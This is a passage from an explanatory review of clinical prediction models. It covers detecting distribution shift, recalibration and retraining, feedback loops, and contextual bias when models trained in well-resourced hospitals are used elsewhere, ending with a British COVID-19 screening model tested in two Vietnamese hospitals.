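A model's inputs can change without much effect on its performance. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto, using a classifier for 14 findings. A two-sample test that combined image summaries with the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, but the average AUROC across the findings stayed fairly stable.

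The classifier may have got worse even though its AUROC stayed stable. The researchers obtained the correct answers by running software on radiologists' reports, and they warn that a shift can affect such software. An average score can also stay steady while performance on some findings drops. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, overall scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings changed more.

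*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) showed more clearly that a detectable change can be harmless. Its chest X-ray classifiers turned each image into 1,024 internal numbers, which the last layer combined into a score for each finding. Because there are far more internal numbers than scores, some changes to the internal numbers cancel out in the last layer. The researchers made six such changes, and the scores moved by no more than rounding error. A test on the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while a test on the scores for five diseases raised none.

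The researchers then altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation, and ran them through two classifiers, which gave 60 cases. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of the cases, and the test on scores did so in 52%. In 22 cases, one measure of calibration improved despite the alteration.

The opposite failure appeared in two other classifiers. The researchers shifted the scores enough to worsen the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. The test on scores detected all four of the larger shifts, but the test on internal numbers detected none.

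No measure was best at predicting every kind of loss of performance. The change in average predicted probability was the best guide to a worse Brier score, but it predicted the loss of AUROC less accurately than a simple guess based on other image changes. The image changes were artificial, and the two main classifiers had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the researchers' minimum of 0.75. The study is strong evidence that an alarm is not the same as a loss of accuracy, but weak evidence about how often one occurs without the other in hospitals.

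Pure concept shift is the hardest case for these methods, because only outcomes can reveal it. A change in the mix of patients can also be hard to detect. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of an eye-screening model that hospitals with poorer cameras come to use more than other hospitals do. The hospital or developer could monitor camera quality, but often nobody has recorded the characteristic that matters.

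### Whether measured shifts predict performance

Fernández-Narro and colleagues, who found that the Boston hospital's data and their models' scores each fell into two groups of years, also tested how closely the two groupings matched. Their data came from the MIMIC-IV database and covered 239,246 admissions, 2.9% of which ended in death. They measured how much each year's data differed from every other year's, then plotted the years as points, placing years farther apart the more their data differed. They made a similar plot from the models' scores and split each plot into two groups.

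The data fell into two groups of years, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. The random forest's sensitivity split one year earlier, into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. A Fisher exact test, which estimates how often two groupings would agree this well by chance, gave p-values of 0.02 to 0.03 for all six performance measures. A second type of model gave similar results.

The agreement is less impressive than those p-values make it look, because there were only 12 yearly points and the test treats them as independent, although neighbouring years tend to resemble each other. Two unrelated measures that each changed steadily over 12 years could easily pass the same test, because they would also split into early and late halves. The study supports checking a model after a large change in records, such as the switch in diagnosis codes, but it does not show that the size of a shift predicts the size of a loss.

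### Recalibrating the model

The mildest repair leaves the model alone and corrects its predicted risks:

log-odds of the corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of the model's risk

The hospital estimates a and b from recent patients, using the same regression that measures calibration. If only prevalence has changed, it can set b to 1 and estimate only a, which moves every prediction in the same direction. If predictions have also become too extreme, as System A's did, the hospital needs to estimate b as well.

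Recalibration needs only past predictions and outcomes, so a hospital can do it even if the supplier keeps the model secret. But as long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk. It therefore does not change AUROC and could not have repaired System D's loss of AUROC.

Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, tried this in 20 Kenyan public hospitals. One of their models, RISC-Malawi, predicts whether a child with pneumonia will die in hospital. In Kenya its calibration intercept was 0.81, so the actual odds of death were about 2.2 times the predicted odds. They estimated a and b from 30,343 children admitted from 2014 to 2018, then tested the corrected model on 20,326 admitted from 2019 to 2021.

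In the later group the intercept was 0.13 and the slope 1.08. Ogero and colleagues concluded that the model had missed the standard for perfect calibration and could still cause harm. That standard is very strict. With the slope close to 1, an intercept of 0.13 means that a predicted risk of 5% corresponds to an actual risk of about 5.7%, compared with almost 11% before the repair. Ranking got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.75. The later patients were also sicker, and the share with severely low blood oxygen rose from 13.4% to 24.0%.

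### Refitting and the amount of data

Refitting keeps the same list of inputs but re-estimates all their weights. Unlike recalibration, it can correct a model when one input has become more or less important, but it needs the full inputs for every patient and many more outcomes.

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021), Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel compared these repairs on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built it from 2,853 American patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009, of whom 17.8% died. They then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, a period with 10,948 patients, of whom 13.2% died. Each quarter had an average of 456 patients and 60 deaths.

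The table shows the results when each update used only the latest quarter. The third column is based on a rough rule, cited by Ogero and colleagues, that the data should include at least 20 deaths for each number a model has to estimate.

| Quarterly update | Numbers estimated | Deaths needed | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
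| Intercept | 1 | 20 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 40 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 |
| Refit | 15 | 300 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 |

Sixty deaths were enough to recalibrate the model but far too few to refit it. After quarterly refitting, the slope was near 0, so a high predicted risk was almost uninformative. Adding the previous seven quarters of data to each refit raised the slope to 0.761 and improved the Brier score to 0.113, which only matched recalibration.

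None of the updates made this a good model. Giving every patient the same 13.2% risk would have scored about 0.115, better than the original model and barely worse than the recalibrated ones. No real hospital could have updated the model this quickly either, because Schnellinger and colleagues used one quarter's one-year outcomes to predict deaths among the next quarter's patients, before those outcomes could have been known.

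The researchers also tried using statistical tests each quarter to choose whether to leave the model alone, recalibrate it or refit it. This cut the number of updates from 24 to 12, but gave a Brier score of 0.116, between the scores for recalibration and refitting.

Refitting did better in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, which examined a model that predicts the outcome of early pregnancies. On later patients, the Brier score improved from 0.172 to 0.165 with a new intercept, 0.158 with a new intercept and slope, and 0.157 with refitting. Adding the level of the hormone progesterone to a revised version of the model lowered the score to 0.150. Statistical tests supported refitting over recalibration, but recalibrating the intercept and slope provided nearly two-thirds of the total improvement from 0.172 to 0.150.

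### Retraining schedules

The strongest way to correct drift in a neural network is to retrain it, which can change every parameter. Subasri and colleagues used a network with 91 inputs and, judging by its published dimensions, roughly 250,000 parameters. Each time they retrained it, they started from its existing parameters, so they needed less data than training from scratch would require.

They simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020 and found that retraining the network when the two-sample test detected a shift worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best results came from testing 1,000 hospital stays at a time, requiring a p-value below 0.01, and updating every 120 days with data from the previous 60, which allowed for late outcomes. Training for longer caused overfitting and made the network forget older patterns. The researchers warn that other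 hospitals would need different settings.

Their paper reports that this schedule raised AUROC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. That is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, yet the paper also reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for five diagnosis groups. The figure may be a misprint. Retraining may well have helped, but the study is not reliable evidence of how much.

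A shift alarm can trigger retraining before anyone knows the outcomes of the patients whose data set it off. The hospital then has to wait for those outcomes or train on data from earlier patients, which may not show the change. Someone also has to test the retrained model before it replaces the old one.

### When a model changes the outcome it predicts

All of these repairs use data on patients' outcomes, but a useful model changes those outcomes. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a dangerous drop in blood pressure, and the ward treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. Without the alert, 40 would have the drop. Early treatment prevents half of these, so the hospital records only 20 drops.

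Anyone who compares the predictions with the records will conclude that the model predicts twice the true risk. Recalibration lowers the log-odds by 0.98, so the next such patient gets a predicted risk of 20%. That is below the threshold, so the ward gets no alert and doesn't treat early. Of the next 100 such patients, 40 have the drop. The model now seems to underestimate risk, and another recalibration would turn the alerts back on.

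The better the treatment prompted by a model's predictions works, the less accurate the model appears. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, a real sepsis alert system. TREWS estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone, but once staff respond to its alerts, the records show outcomes after extra treatment.

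This may explain part of the decline in Kopanitsa's Systems A and B. Both prompted staff to act, and both came to overestimate high risks. However, the share of System A's patients who went to intensive care barely changed, so any preventive effect was probably small.

Feedback can also make a bad model look good. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital withholds ECMO below 10%. The patients die, so a retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients. Ordinary monitoring would not detect a problem because the predictions match the outcomes, even if ECMO had by then improved enough to save some of these patients.

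### Ways to avoid the feedback trap

The hospital first has to decide which risk to measure, such as the risk if nobody acts on the alert. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) calls this a causal target and explains that it limits which data the hospital can use and requires extra assumptions.

A randomised trial provides the most trustworthy data. The hospital, or a group of hospitals, randomly chooses which wards use the model and compares their patients with those in the other wards. In the example above, wards without the model would record 40 events per 100 high-risk patients, which confirms that the predictions are right and, when compared with the wards using the model, that the alerts help. But 20 of those events could have been prevented, so the trial becomes hard to justify continuing once the benefit is clear. Trials are also expensive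 and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

Another approach is to model the treatment as well as the disease, so that the system predicts a patient's risk with and without treatment. Suppose doctors treat 80 of 100 patients, and 8 of the 20 untreated patients have the event. Counting each untreated patient five times gives an estimate of 40 events per 100 patients without treatment. This is correct only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If doctors left the healthiest-looking patients untreated for reasons they never recorded, perhaps only 2 of the 20 would have the event, and the estimate would be 10 per 100 when the true figure is still 40.

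Hospitals can also record how often staff follow alerts, which helps them interpret apparent drift, although it does not reveal the untreated risk. If staff act on nearly all alerts and the model starts to overestimate risk, successful treatment is a plausible explanation, and the hospital should examine it before recalibrating. Balcarcel and colleagues consider ignoring treatment and hoping that feedback is small to be the least desirable approach, but they accept that it can be reasonable when a model does not influence care.

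### Monitoring with few staff and incomplete records

Even basic monitoring requires a hospital to store each prediction, link it to the patient's outcome and assign someone to review the results. In the Kenyan network, trained clerks enter data from admission forms and other notes after each child is discharged or dies. Despite this, 68.3% of the records for recalibrating RISC-Malawi lacked at least one value the analysis needed.

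Ogero and colleagues filled the gaps by creating 70 versions of the data with different plausible values, then combining the results. This method takes statistical skill and assumes that the recorded information can explain why values are missing. If staff skip measurements when a child needs emergency care, and nothing else in the record reflects this, the filled-in values will make the sickest children look healthier than they were.

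Small patient numbers are just as serious a problem. The group used for recalibration averages about 300 children per hospital per year. The researchers calculated that RISC-Malawi needed at least 1,619, so an average hospital working alone would need more than five years to collect enough data. Monitoring would also be slow. At a death rate of 8%, a hospital with 300 such patients would expect 24 deaths a year, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 15 to 33. If the true rate rose to 10%, the hospital might not be able to detect the change from one year's figures.

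Tests that don't need outcomes also require many patients. In Kore and colleagues' experiments, a test on 500 X-rays could not detect even large increases in the share of men. A test on 4,000 detected an increase only when extra male patients replaced 40% of the sample. A clinic that takes 20 X-rays a day would need 200 days to collect 4,000.

More frequent checks create extra work. If a hospital tests 20 inputs every week and investigates each p-value below 0.05, it can expect about 52 false alarms a year. The tests also do not identify the cause of a shift, so someone has to find out whether the patients, the equipment or the record system changed.

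A hospital with few staff could start by counting missing inputs and alerts each week. Missing inputs accompanied poor calibration in all four of Kopanitsa's systems, and a count can reveal a broken data connection within days. Counting missing inputs is less useful where most records are already incomplete. If the share with gaps rose from 68% to 75%, for example, the population stability index would be only about 0.02.

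Where outcomes are available, a simple next step is to compare the total number of predicted deaths with the number recorded. A small hospital usually has only enough data to correct the model's intercept. Hospitals that share data, as the Kenyan hospitals did, can make more extensive corrections. But a shared correction reflects the average hospital, so it could worsen predictions at a hospital whose patients or treatments have changed differently from the rest.

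## Contextual bias: why training in well-resourced hospitals can mislead

A model can be wrong from its first day in a new hospital, before any drift occurs. In *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (2019), Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that such errors are a predictable result of how companies develop medical AI. They usually train it on records from well-resourced hospitals, but much of its promise lies in bringing specialist skill to places with few specialists, where the patients, staff and equipment are different. Price calls the resulting error contextual bias, and it can arise even if every patient in the original hospital received excellent care.

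The possible benefit is large because copying software costs far less than training a doctor. Price gives the example of Liberia, which in 2016 had 298 doctors, including six ophthalmologists, for 4.5 million people.

### Why developers train models in well-resourced hospitals

Medical models are often trained in well-resourced hospitals mainly because those hospitals have the most usable data. In 2008 only about 10% of American hospitals had electronic health records, and those hospitals were mostly well-resourced. Nearly all hospitals had them by 2017, but a developer who wants to follow patients over many years still depends on the early adopters. Useful records also require servers, data staff and quality checks. American privacy law adds to the cost, since a hospital that wants to use records for research generally has to get each patient's authorisation or remove identifying details.

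As a result, a few hospitals supply much of the data. By 2019, more than 500 medical AI studies had used MIMIC, the Beth Israel Deaconess database. Academic medical centres make up only about 2% to 6% of American hospitals, depending on the estimate.

A famous hospital also helps to sell a product. IBM advertised that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York, had trained Watson for Oncology, its system for recommending cancer treatment. Price argues that the law adds to this incentive, although it doesn't require developers to use data from leading hospitals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, had no explicit standard for where training data should come from, so using a leading hospital's records removed one possible reason for doubt. If the software injured someone, the developer could also more easily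 argue that it had taken due care. Insurers deciding whether to pay for the software might treat the hospital's reputation as a sign of quality.

Price bases this account on legal reasoning and a few interviews, and did not measure how developers choose their data. One industry insider told him that data were a "need to have" and easier FDA approval a "nice to have", and Price considers liability a minor influence. But if several incentives lead developers to well-resourced hospitals, removing one may change little. For example, a free database from small clinics would not attract a developer who mainly wanted a famous hospital's name.

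Not every developer follows this pattern. In *Challenges in digital medicine applications in under-resourced settings*, a developer of software that detects tuberculosis reports training it on data from screening programmes in Africa, Asia and elsewhere. Price also notes that where data come from matters less if they are highly standardised, as eye photographs are, and that developers using foreign data may depend less on elite hospitals.

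Clinical AI data are still spread very unevenly across countries. Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, examined 600 clinical AI papers from 2019. Of the 505 that clearly stated where their data came from, 40.8% used American data and 13.7% used Chinese data. Only two used African data, one from Zambia and one from South Africa. These figures are broken down by country, not by type of hospital, so they don't show how many of the American datasets came from elite centres.

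### Errors caused by different patients

A well-resourced hospital may see different patients from the hospitals around it. In New York City in 2009, white patients were three times as likely as Black patients to be admitted to an academic medical centre, even after researchers adjusted for insurance, age and sex. The ratio was still above two after the Affordable Care Act extended health insurance. Academic centres in Boston did not show this disparity.

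Price uses two examples from ordinary medicine to show how a model could go wrong. The first is clopidogrel, a drug that helps prevent heart attacks and strokes but is less effective in people with a certain gene variant. About 10–20% of people of European descent carry the variant, compared with 23–45% of people of East Asian descent and 40–77% of Pacific Islanders. In the early clinical studies, 95% of participants were of European descent, so the drug appeared to work more widely than it does. A model trained on similar patients could recommend it too often in Hawaii.

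The second is a genetic test for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart wall that can cause sudden death. Black Americans were underrepresented in the data behind the test. Doctors therefore told many Black patients that they were at risk because of a mutation that does not increase their risk.

Records from a wider range of patients could correct both kinds of error.

### Errors caused by different resources

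Differences in hospitals' resources cause a less familiar problem, which Price illustrates with chemotherapy. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, it may make sense to give a patient a powerful combination of drugs with potentially fatal side effects, because specialist nurses can spot complications and intervene. In a community hospital without those nurses, a milder treatment may be safer. A model trained only at Memorial Sloan Kettering could recommend the powerful drugs in both places.

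Surgery can involve the same choice. A surgeon who is removing an inflamed gallbladder sometimes finds signs of cancer during the operation. If the surgeon has enough skill and the right instruments, removing the cancer immediately gives the patient the best chance of long-term survival. A surgeon who lacks them might injure the liver, or tear the gallbladder and spread the cancer. Stopping and sending the patient to a better-equipped hospital carries little risk apart from the delay. A model that learned from expert surgeons might recommend removing the cancer immediately in every hospital.

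Staff can easily ignore a recommendation they can't carry out, such as a scan at a hospital with no scanner. The chemotherapy error is harder to notice because the community hospital may well have the drugs.

Recommendations that a hospital can't follow may still affect it over time. If software keeps recommending PET scans, an expensive type of imaging, doctors may press their hospital to buy a scanner. Price worries that models trained in expensive hospitals could spread expensive habits this way. The purchase might be justified, but the recommendations might only reflect how often the original hospital used its scanner. The evidence on costs is mixed, and Price cites a 2019 study suggesting that teaching hospitals may be less expensive than people had thought.

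### Why more data from the same hospital do not help

A simple equation makes the chemotherapy argument precise. Let r be 1 in a hospital with specialist nurses and 0 in a hospital without them. For a particular type of patient, the change in the chance of survival from choosing the stronger drugs over the milder ones is

b + c × r,

where b is the change without specialist nurses and c is the extra benefit of having them.

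Suppose the stronger drugs control the cancer in 60% of patients and the milder drugs in 55%. The stronger drugs cause a life-threatening complication in 30% of patients, and the milder ones cause none. At the specialist centre 5% of these complications are fatal, compared with 50% at the community hospital. A patient survives only if the drugs control the cancer and no complication is fatal.

| | Specialist centre (r = 1) | Community hospital (r = 0) |
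|---|---|---|
| Deaths from complications, stronger drugs | 1.5% | 15% |
| Survival, stronger drugs | 59.1% | 51.0% |
| Survival, milder drugs | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Change from choosing stronger drugs | +4.1 points | −4.0 points |

In this example, b is −4.0 and c is 8.1. But r is always 1 in the specialist centre's records, so a developer can estimate only the sum, b + c = 4.1. The records would look the same if b were 4.1 and c were 0, in which case the stronger drugs would be better everywhere. Another million patients from the specialist centre would make the estimate more precise without showing which values of b and c were correct.

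Conditions within a real hospital do vary somewhat. A specialist centre may have fewer nurses at night, for instance, and patients who fall ill then might provide some information about c. But a thinly staffed night at a cancer centre is very different from a hospital with no cancer nurses, and patients who fall ill at night may differ in other ways.

The error can be described as covariate shift or concept shift. If nursing is one of the model's inputs, the move is a covariate shift to a setting that the training data did not include. If nobody recorded nursing, the move looks like concept shift, because patients who appear identical need different treatment.

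Knowledge from outside the training data can help. In the example, the stronger drugs are better only if fewer than about 28% of complications are fatal. A community hospital that knew its own figure was about 50% could see that the recommendation was wrong, but only if someone knew to check that figure. Price accepts that developers can build resource limits into a model, but argues that this takes more data than well-resourced hospitals can provide.

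A model that copies doctors' decisions has the same weakness as one that learns from patients' outcomes. Watson for Oncology based its advice on what doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering said they would do for similar patients. Those decisions could be correct for that hospital, but they don't show what the same doctors would choose if they had no specialist nurses.

### Biased care and unrepresentative samples

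Contextual bias is different from bias in the original care. Price cites a widely used American program that estimated patients' health needs from the cost of their care. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on comparable white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Its estimates would be wrong even in the hospitals that supplied the data. The chemotherapy recommendation, by contrast, is right at the specialist centre and becomes wrong only when the model is used elsewhere.

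Sampling bias arises when the training data leave out some of the people the model will serve. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes a form called activity bias, in which data come mainly from regions with the equipment and staff to collect them. Price also counts errors from different patient populations as contextual bias, so contextual bias overlaps with sampling bias. His argument about resources is more distinctive, because the chemotherapy recommendation would still be wrong for the community hospital even if its patients were identical to the specialist centre's.

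Some researchers use a broader term, deployment bias, for any error that comes from using a model outside the setting it was designed for. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* applies the term to models moved from academic centres to rural hospitals without recalibration.

### Detecting disease and recommending treatment

The argument is strongest for models that recommend treatment. Price points out that being in a leading Boston hospital rather than a rural Nigerian clinic does not change whether a patient has bleeding around the brain. A detection model may still be less accurate in the rural clinic because the patients or scanners are different. Researchers can measure any loss of accuracy by comparing the model's results with confirmed diagnoses, as they have done for blood tests and medical images.

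Recommendations are harder to check because a patient's record shows what happened after the treatment the patient received, but not what would have happened after the alternative. Agreement with expert doctors is a poor substitute for that missing evidence if the experts work in a different type of hospital. A chatbot can also recommend care that doesn't suit a clinic when the question leaves out what the clinic is able to do.

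Resources can affect the threshold a clinic chooses for a detection model. They also affect models that predict death or recovery, since treatment changes the outcome. A child with pneumonia is more likely to survive in a hospital with a reliable oxygen supply. Using such predictions to decide who gets treatment can worsen inequality. In a newspaper article that Price quotes, Dhruv Khullar warns that if poorer patients do worse after organ transplants, a model may predict that they will benefit less and recommend against the operation.

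### The objection that all medicine is contextual

Doctors already apply knowledge from one setting in another. Many trained in large academic hospitals before moving to small ones, and companies often test drugs on groups that do not represent everyone who will take them. So it is fair to ask why AI needs special attention.

Price agrees that AI shares this limitation with the rest of medicine, but thinks it is worth pointing out because people expect AI to overcome it. He also argues that the error is harder to see in software that gives no reasons. A doctor who reads that the preferred treatment needs specialist support can choose a simpler one. If a program just names the treatment, the doctor cannot tell whether the choice reflects something about the patient or only the hospital where the model was trained. This argument is weaker for a program that accurately explains its recommendations.

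He gives most weight to the expectation that AI will improve with use. Unlike a drug, a machine learning system could in principle change after approval by learning from its mistakes in a new clinic. To make this possible, someone has to record patients' outcomes and send them to the developer. The clinics most likely to receive bad recommendations are the least likely to have the staff and computer systems to do this. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (2026) describes a related problem in poorer countries, where health data systems rarely give clinicians anything useful.

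### Possible remedies

Price doubts that clinicians would catch and reject enough of the unsuitable recommendations. Doctors often do not know which treatment is best, and some community surgeons already attempt the risky gallbladder operation. People also tend to accept a computer's advice even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency called automation bias. Doctors who rely on software for years may lose the skills they need to check it.

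The more basic difficulty is that the software would be most useful where no specialist can check it. *Legal and ethical principles governing the use of artificial intelligence*, which examines radiology in South Africa, contrasts rich countries, where AI supports highly skilled staff, with poorer ones, where it is meant to make up for a lack of specialists. A nurse working alone can see that a recommended drug is out of stock, but may not know that one on the shelf is too dangerous to give there.

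Labels could state where a model was trained and what resources it assumes. But researchers don't yet know which differences between hospitals matter enough to include, and doctors often use medical products in ways their labels don't cover. Price cites a study of heart procedures in American children in which half of all procedures and 99% of stent implantations involved such use. If low-resource clinics did obey a label restricting the model to well-resourced hospitals, they would avoid the error but lose any benefit from the model.

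Price prefers public investment in more representative data. His main example is All of Us, an American programme to collect health records and genetic data from more than a million people. It aimed to recruit half its participants from groups that medical research has traditionally underrepresented. The programme directly addresses differences between patients, but it addresses differences in resources only indirectly, because some participants will receive care in poorly resourced clinics.

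The equation above shows why that may not be enough. To estimate b and c separately, researchers need data on some patients treated with specialist nurses and some treated without them, and a record of which were which. They must also separate the effect of nursing from other differences between the hospitals. If the sickest patients travel to specialist centres, a simple comparison of survival rates could make those centres look worse than they are.

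Price also proposes that the FDA require developers to test a model in the kinds of low-resource settings where hospitals are likely to use it. This would give developers a reason to pay for data collection there, and the new data would make later tests cheaper. In the short term, some developers would need expensive new clinical trials. A partial precedent is a 1993 American law that requires clinical research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and minorities.

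Price suggests including the cost of care when a model scores possible treatments, so that a small health benefit does not justify any expense. He thinks this would be difficult in the United States, where rationing is politically sensitive and many hospitals earn more by providing more care. The first systems that account for money might instead optimise for a hospital's revenue.

### The evidence and the risk of rejecting useful tools

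Price acknowledged in 2019 that he could not yet point to any real case of the problems he predicted. Most systems that recommended treatment were still in development, and he accepted that careful developers and regulators might prevent the problems altogether.

Watson for Oncology was the best-known system of this kind, but its record is hard to interpret. In a Thai study, some disagreements between Watson and local oncologists came from the oncologists' preferences, which might reflect local conditions or just habit. The health news site STAT reported in 2018 that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that the system had learned from invented patient records. These reports are not clear evidence of contextual bias, because training on invented patients could produce bad advice in any hospital, including the one that trained the system.

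More recent evidence includes interviews with 22 clinicians in rural China, which Shahid, Nisha and colleagues (2026) cite in *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare*. The clinicians doubted that an AI decision-support system suited local conditions. Their concern closely matches Price's, but interviews cannot show whether the system's advice harmed patients.

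Price also warns against trying too hard to remove contextual bias. A model trained only in rural Indian health centres would suit similar centres, but it could not learn from the best-equipped hospitals. A model that had to give the same advice everywhere might never recommend a complex operation, even to a hospital that could perform it safely.

He especially worries that people will reject an imperfect model because they compare it with perfect care, a mistake known as the Nirvana fallacy. Without such a model, many patients would see no specialist. A model that misses some cases of eye disease may still help a clinic where nobody else can examine the retina. This argument is weaker for the chemotherapy model in the example, because the community hospital already has a safer treatment and following the model would lower survival from 55% to 51%.

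### Low- and middle-income countries

Price wrote mainly about the United States, but differences in resources between countries can be much larger. Balsari made a similar argument about "context-laden algorithms" in *Will AI help universalize health care?* (September 2019). He compared them to the long-standing practice of judging patients around the world by what doctors considered normal in European men.

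In *Contextual bias, the democratization of healthcare, and medical artificial intelligence*, Weissglass (2022) applies the argument to low- and middle-income countries. He considers wider access to care the greatest moral promise of medical AI, and expects improvements in these countries to matter far more than further advances in rich ones. But developers build almost all medical AI in high-income countries, and he argues that the radical differences in healthcare between the two settings create an extraordinary risk of contextual bias. He calls for careful attention to local conditions and proposes policies to deal with the resulting ethical problems, but does not conclude that poorer countries should do without the technology.

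His definition of contextual bias covers any significant difference between the setting the training data came from and the setting where people use the model. It is useful as a general warning, but it does not identify which difference causes an error. Distinguishing patients from resources still matters in practice, because a larger sample may correct an error caused by different patients but not one caused by a lack of nurses.

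Recent work extends this concern beyond training data. Maccaro, a researcher at the University of Naples Federico II, argues that most ethical frameworks for medical AI assume the institutions and infrastructure of richer countries. For example, a rule that a specialist must review every recommendation would be hard to follow in a district with no specialist. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* raises a similar doubt about relying on American or European approval in other countries, because the standards behind that approval may not suit local care.

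Estimates of the problem's size are still weak. Shahid and colleagues report that more than 60% of AI tools in low- and middle-income countries rely on data from high-income countries, and that locally trained models have 25% to 30% higher predictive validity. They did not assess the quality of the 60 sources they reviewed. Elsewhere they describe the same 60% as relying on unrepresentative data, which is a different claim.

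*Generalisability through local validation* (2021) argues that hospitals can use existing models if they first test and recalibrate them for local patients, which is faster than waiting for representative data. But a model that recommends treatments must be checked separately for each one. If the community hospital in the chemotherapy example lowered both survival estimates by the same amount, the model would still recommend the stronger drugs.

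Testing those drugs locally would also be dangerous, since 15% of the patients who received them would die of complications. It would be safer to first find out how often the hospital's staff save patients who develop similar complications after other treatments.

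## A British model in two Vietnamese hospitals, and ways to adapt it

Yang and colleagues tested their COVID-19 screening model from Oxford at four British hospital groups and two Vietnamese hospitals. They published the results in September 2024, but the records date from the pandemic and end in December 2022.

The model was meant to help emergency department staff decide which new arrivals to isolate while waiting for results from PCR, the standard laboratory test for the virus. In an earlier trial in Oxford, a version of the model produced results a median of almost seven hours before PCR. Yang and colleagues hoped that a similar tool would help Vietnamese hospitals make the best use of scarce beds, ventilators and doctors.

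The training set included 701 Oxford patients who had tested positive for COVID-19 by the end of June 2020. Testing at that stage was too patchy to show who did not have the virus, so the researchers took the comparison group from before December 2019. They matched each positive patient by age with 20 of these earlier patients, so about 5% of the training set had COVID-19.

### Results in Britain and Vietnam

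The Vietnamese records contained only 14 of the 25 inputs that the researchers had used in Britain. The 14 were five vital signs, four basic blood count measures and five other blood tests. The missing inputs included C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and separate counts of each type of white blood cell. Yang and colleagues therefore trained new models on the shared inputs, which lowered AUROC at the British sites by about 0.05 to 0.10.

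They tried logistic regression, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. In the table, the British AUROCs are ranges across all three models. All other results are for the neural network, which did best in Vietnam.

| Test site | Records | Patients | With COVID-19 | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Oct 2020–Mar 2021 | 22,857 | 8.8% | 0.784–0.803 | 71.8% |
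| Portsmouth | Mar 2020–Feb 2021 | 37,896 | 5.3% | 0.812–0.817 | 83.5% |
| Birmingham | Dec 2019–Oct 2020 | 10,293 | 4.3% | 0.757–0.776 | 69.0% |
| Bedfordshire | Jan–Mar 2021 | 1,177 | 12.2% | 0.773–0.804 | 68.8% |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Dec 2020–Dec 2022 | 1,820 | 74.7% | 0.577 | 90.8% |
| Hanoi | Nov 2020–Dec 2022 | 1,611 | 65.4% | 0.515 | 83.1% |

The high sensitivity in Vietnam is misleading, because the model flagged nearly everyone. Its specificity was 13.9% in Ho Chi Minh City and 15.9% in Hanoi. The sensitivity and specificity in Ho Chi Minh City imply that it flagged about 1,631 of the 1,820 patients there. Of those flagged, 76% had COVID-19, compared with 75% of all patients. About two-thirds of the roughly 189 patients it did not flag also had the disease.

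In Hanoi the model flagged 83.1% of infected patients and 84.1% of uninfected ones. The 95% confidence interval for its AUROC ran from 0.491 to 0.541, so there is no clear evidence that it ranked patients better than chance.

### Why the model ranked patients so poorly

Prevalence was far higher in Vietnam, but a change in prevalence alone does not affect AUROC. The infected patients, the uninfected patients, or both must also have differed from their British counterparts in the data the model used.

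Much of the failure probably comes from differences between the patients without COVID-19 in the two countries. In Oxford, the model learned to distinguish people with COVID-19 from a broad range of earlier hospital patients, including some with broken bones. Fever and fast breathing would separate those groups fairly well. The Vietnamese records came from intensive care patients at infectious disease hospitals, where those without COVID-19 often had bacterial pneumonia or another serious infection. These infections cause many of the same signs as COVID-19, which would explain why the model flagged most of these patients.

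It is less clear how much sicker the Vietnamese patients were. Yang and colleagues describe them as mostly severe cases. However, a companion study of the Ho Chi Minh City hospital, *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, 2024), notes that intensive care patients in poorer countries are often less ill than those in rich ones, because intensive care may be the only place where a patient can get oxygen or intravenous fluids.

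The companion study also found signs that staff measured some inputs differently. It compared each input using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two hospitals in the share of patients at or below any given value. Between Ho Chi Minh City and the British sites, the gap was 64 to 80 percentage points for respiratory rate and temperature, and below 50 for every other input. The researchers suggest that busy staff may have counted breaths carefully only when a patient looked unwell, and that the hospital's non-digital thermometers gave less detailed readings. Respiratory rate was the most important input in their XGBoost model, so inconsistent counting could make its predictions much less accurate.

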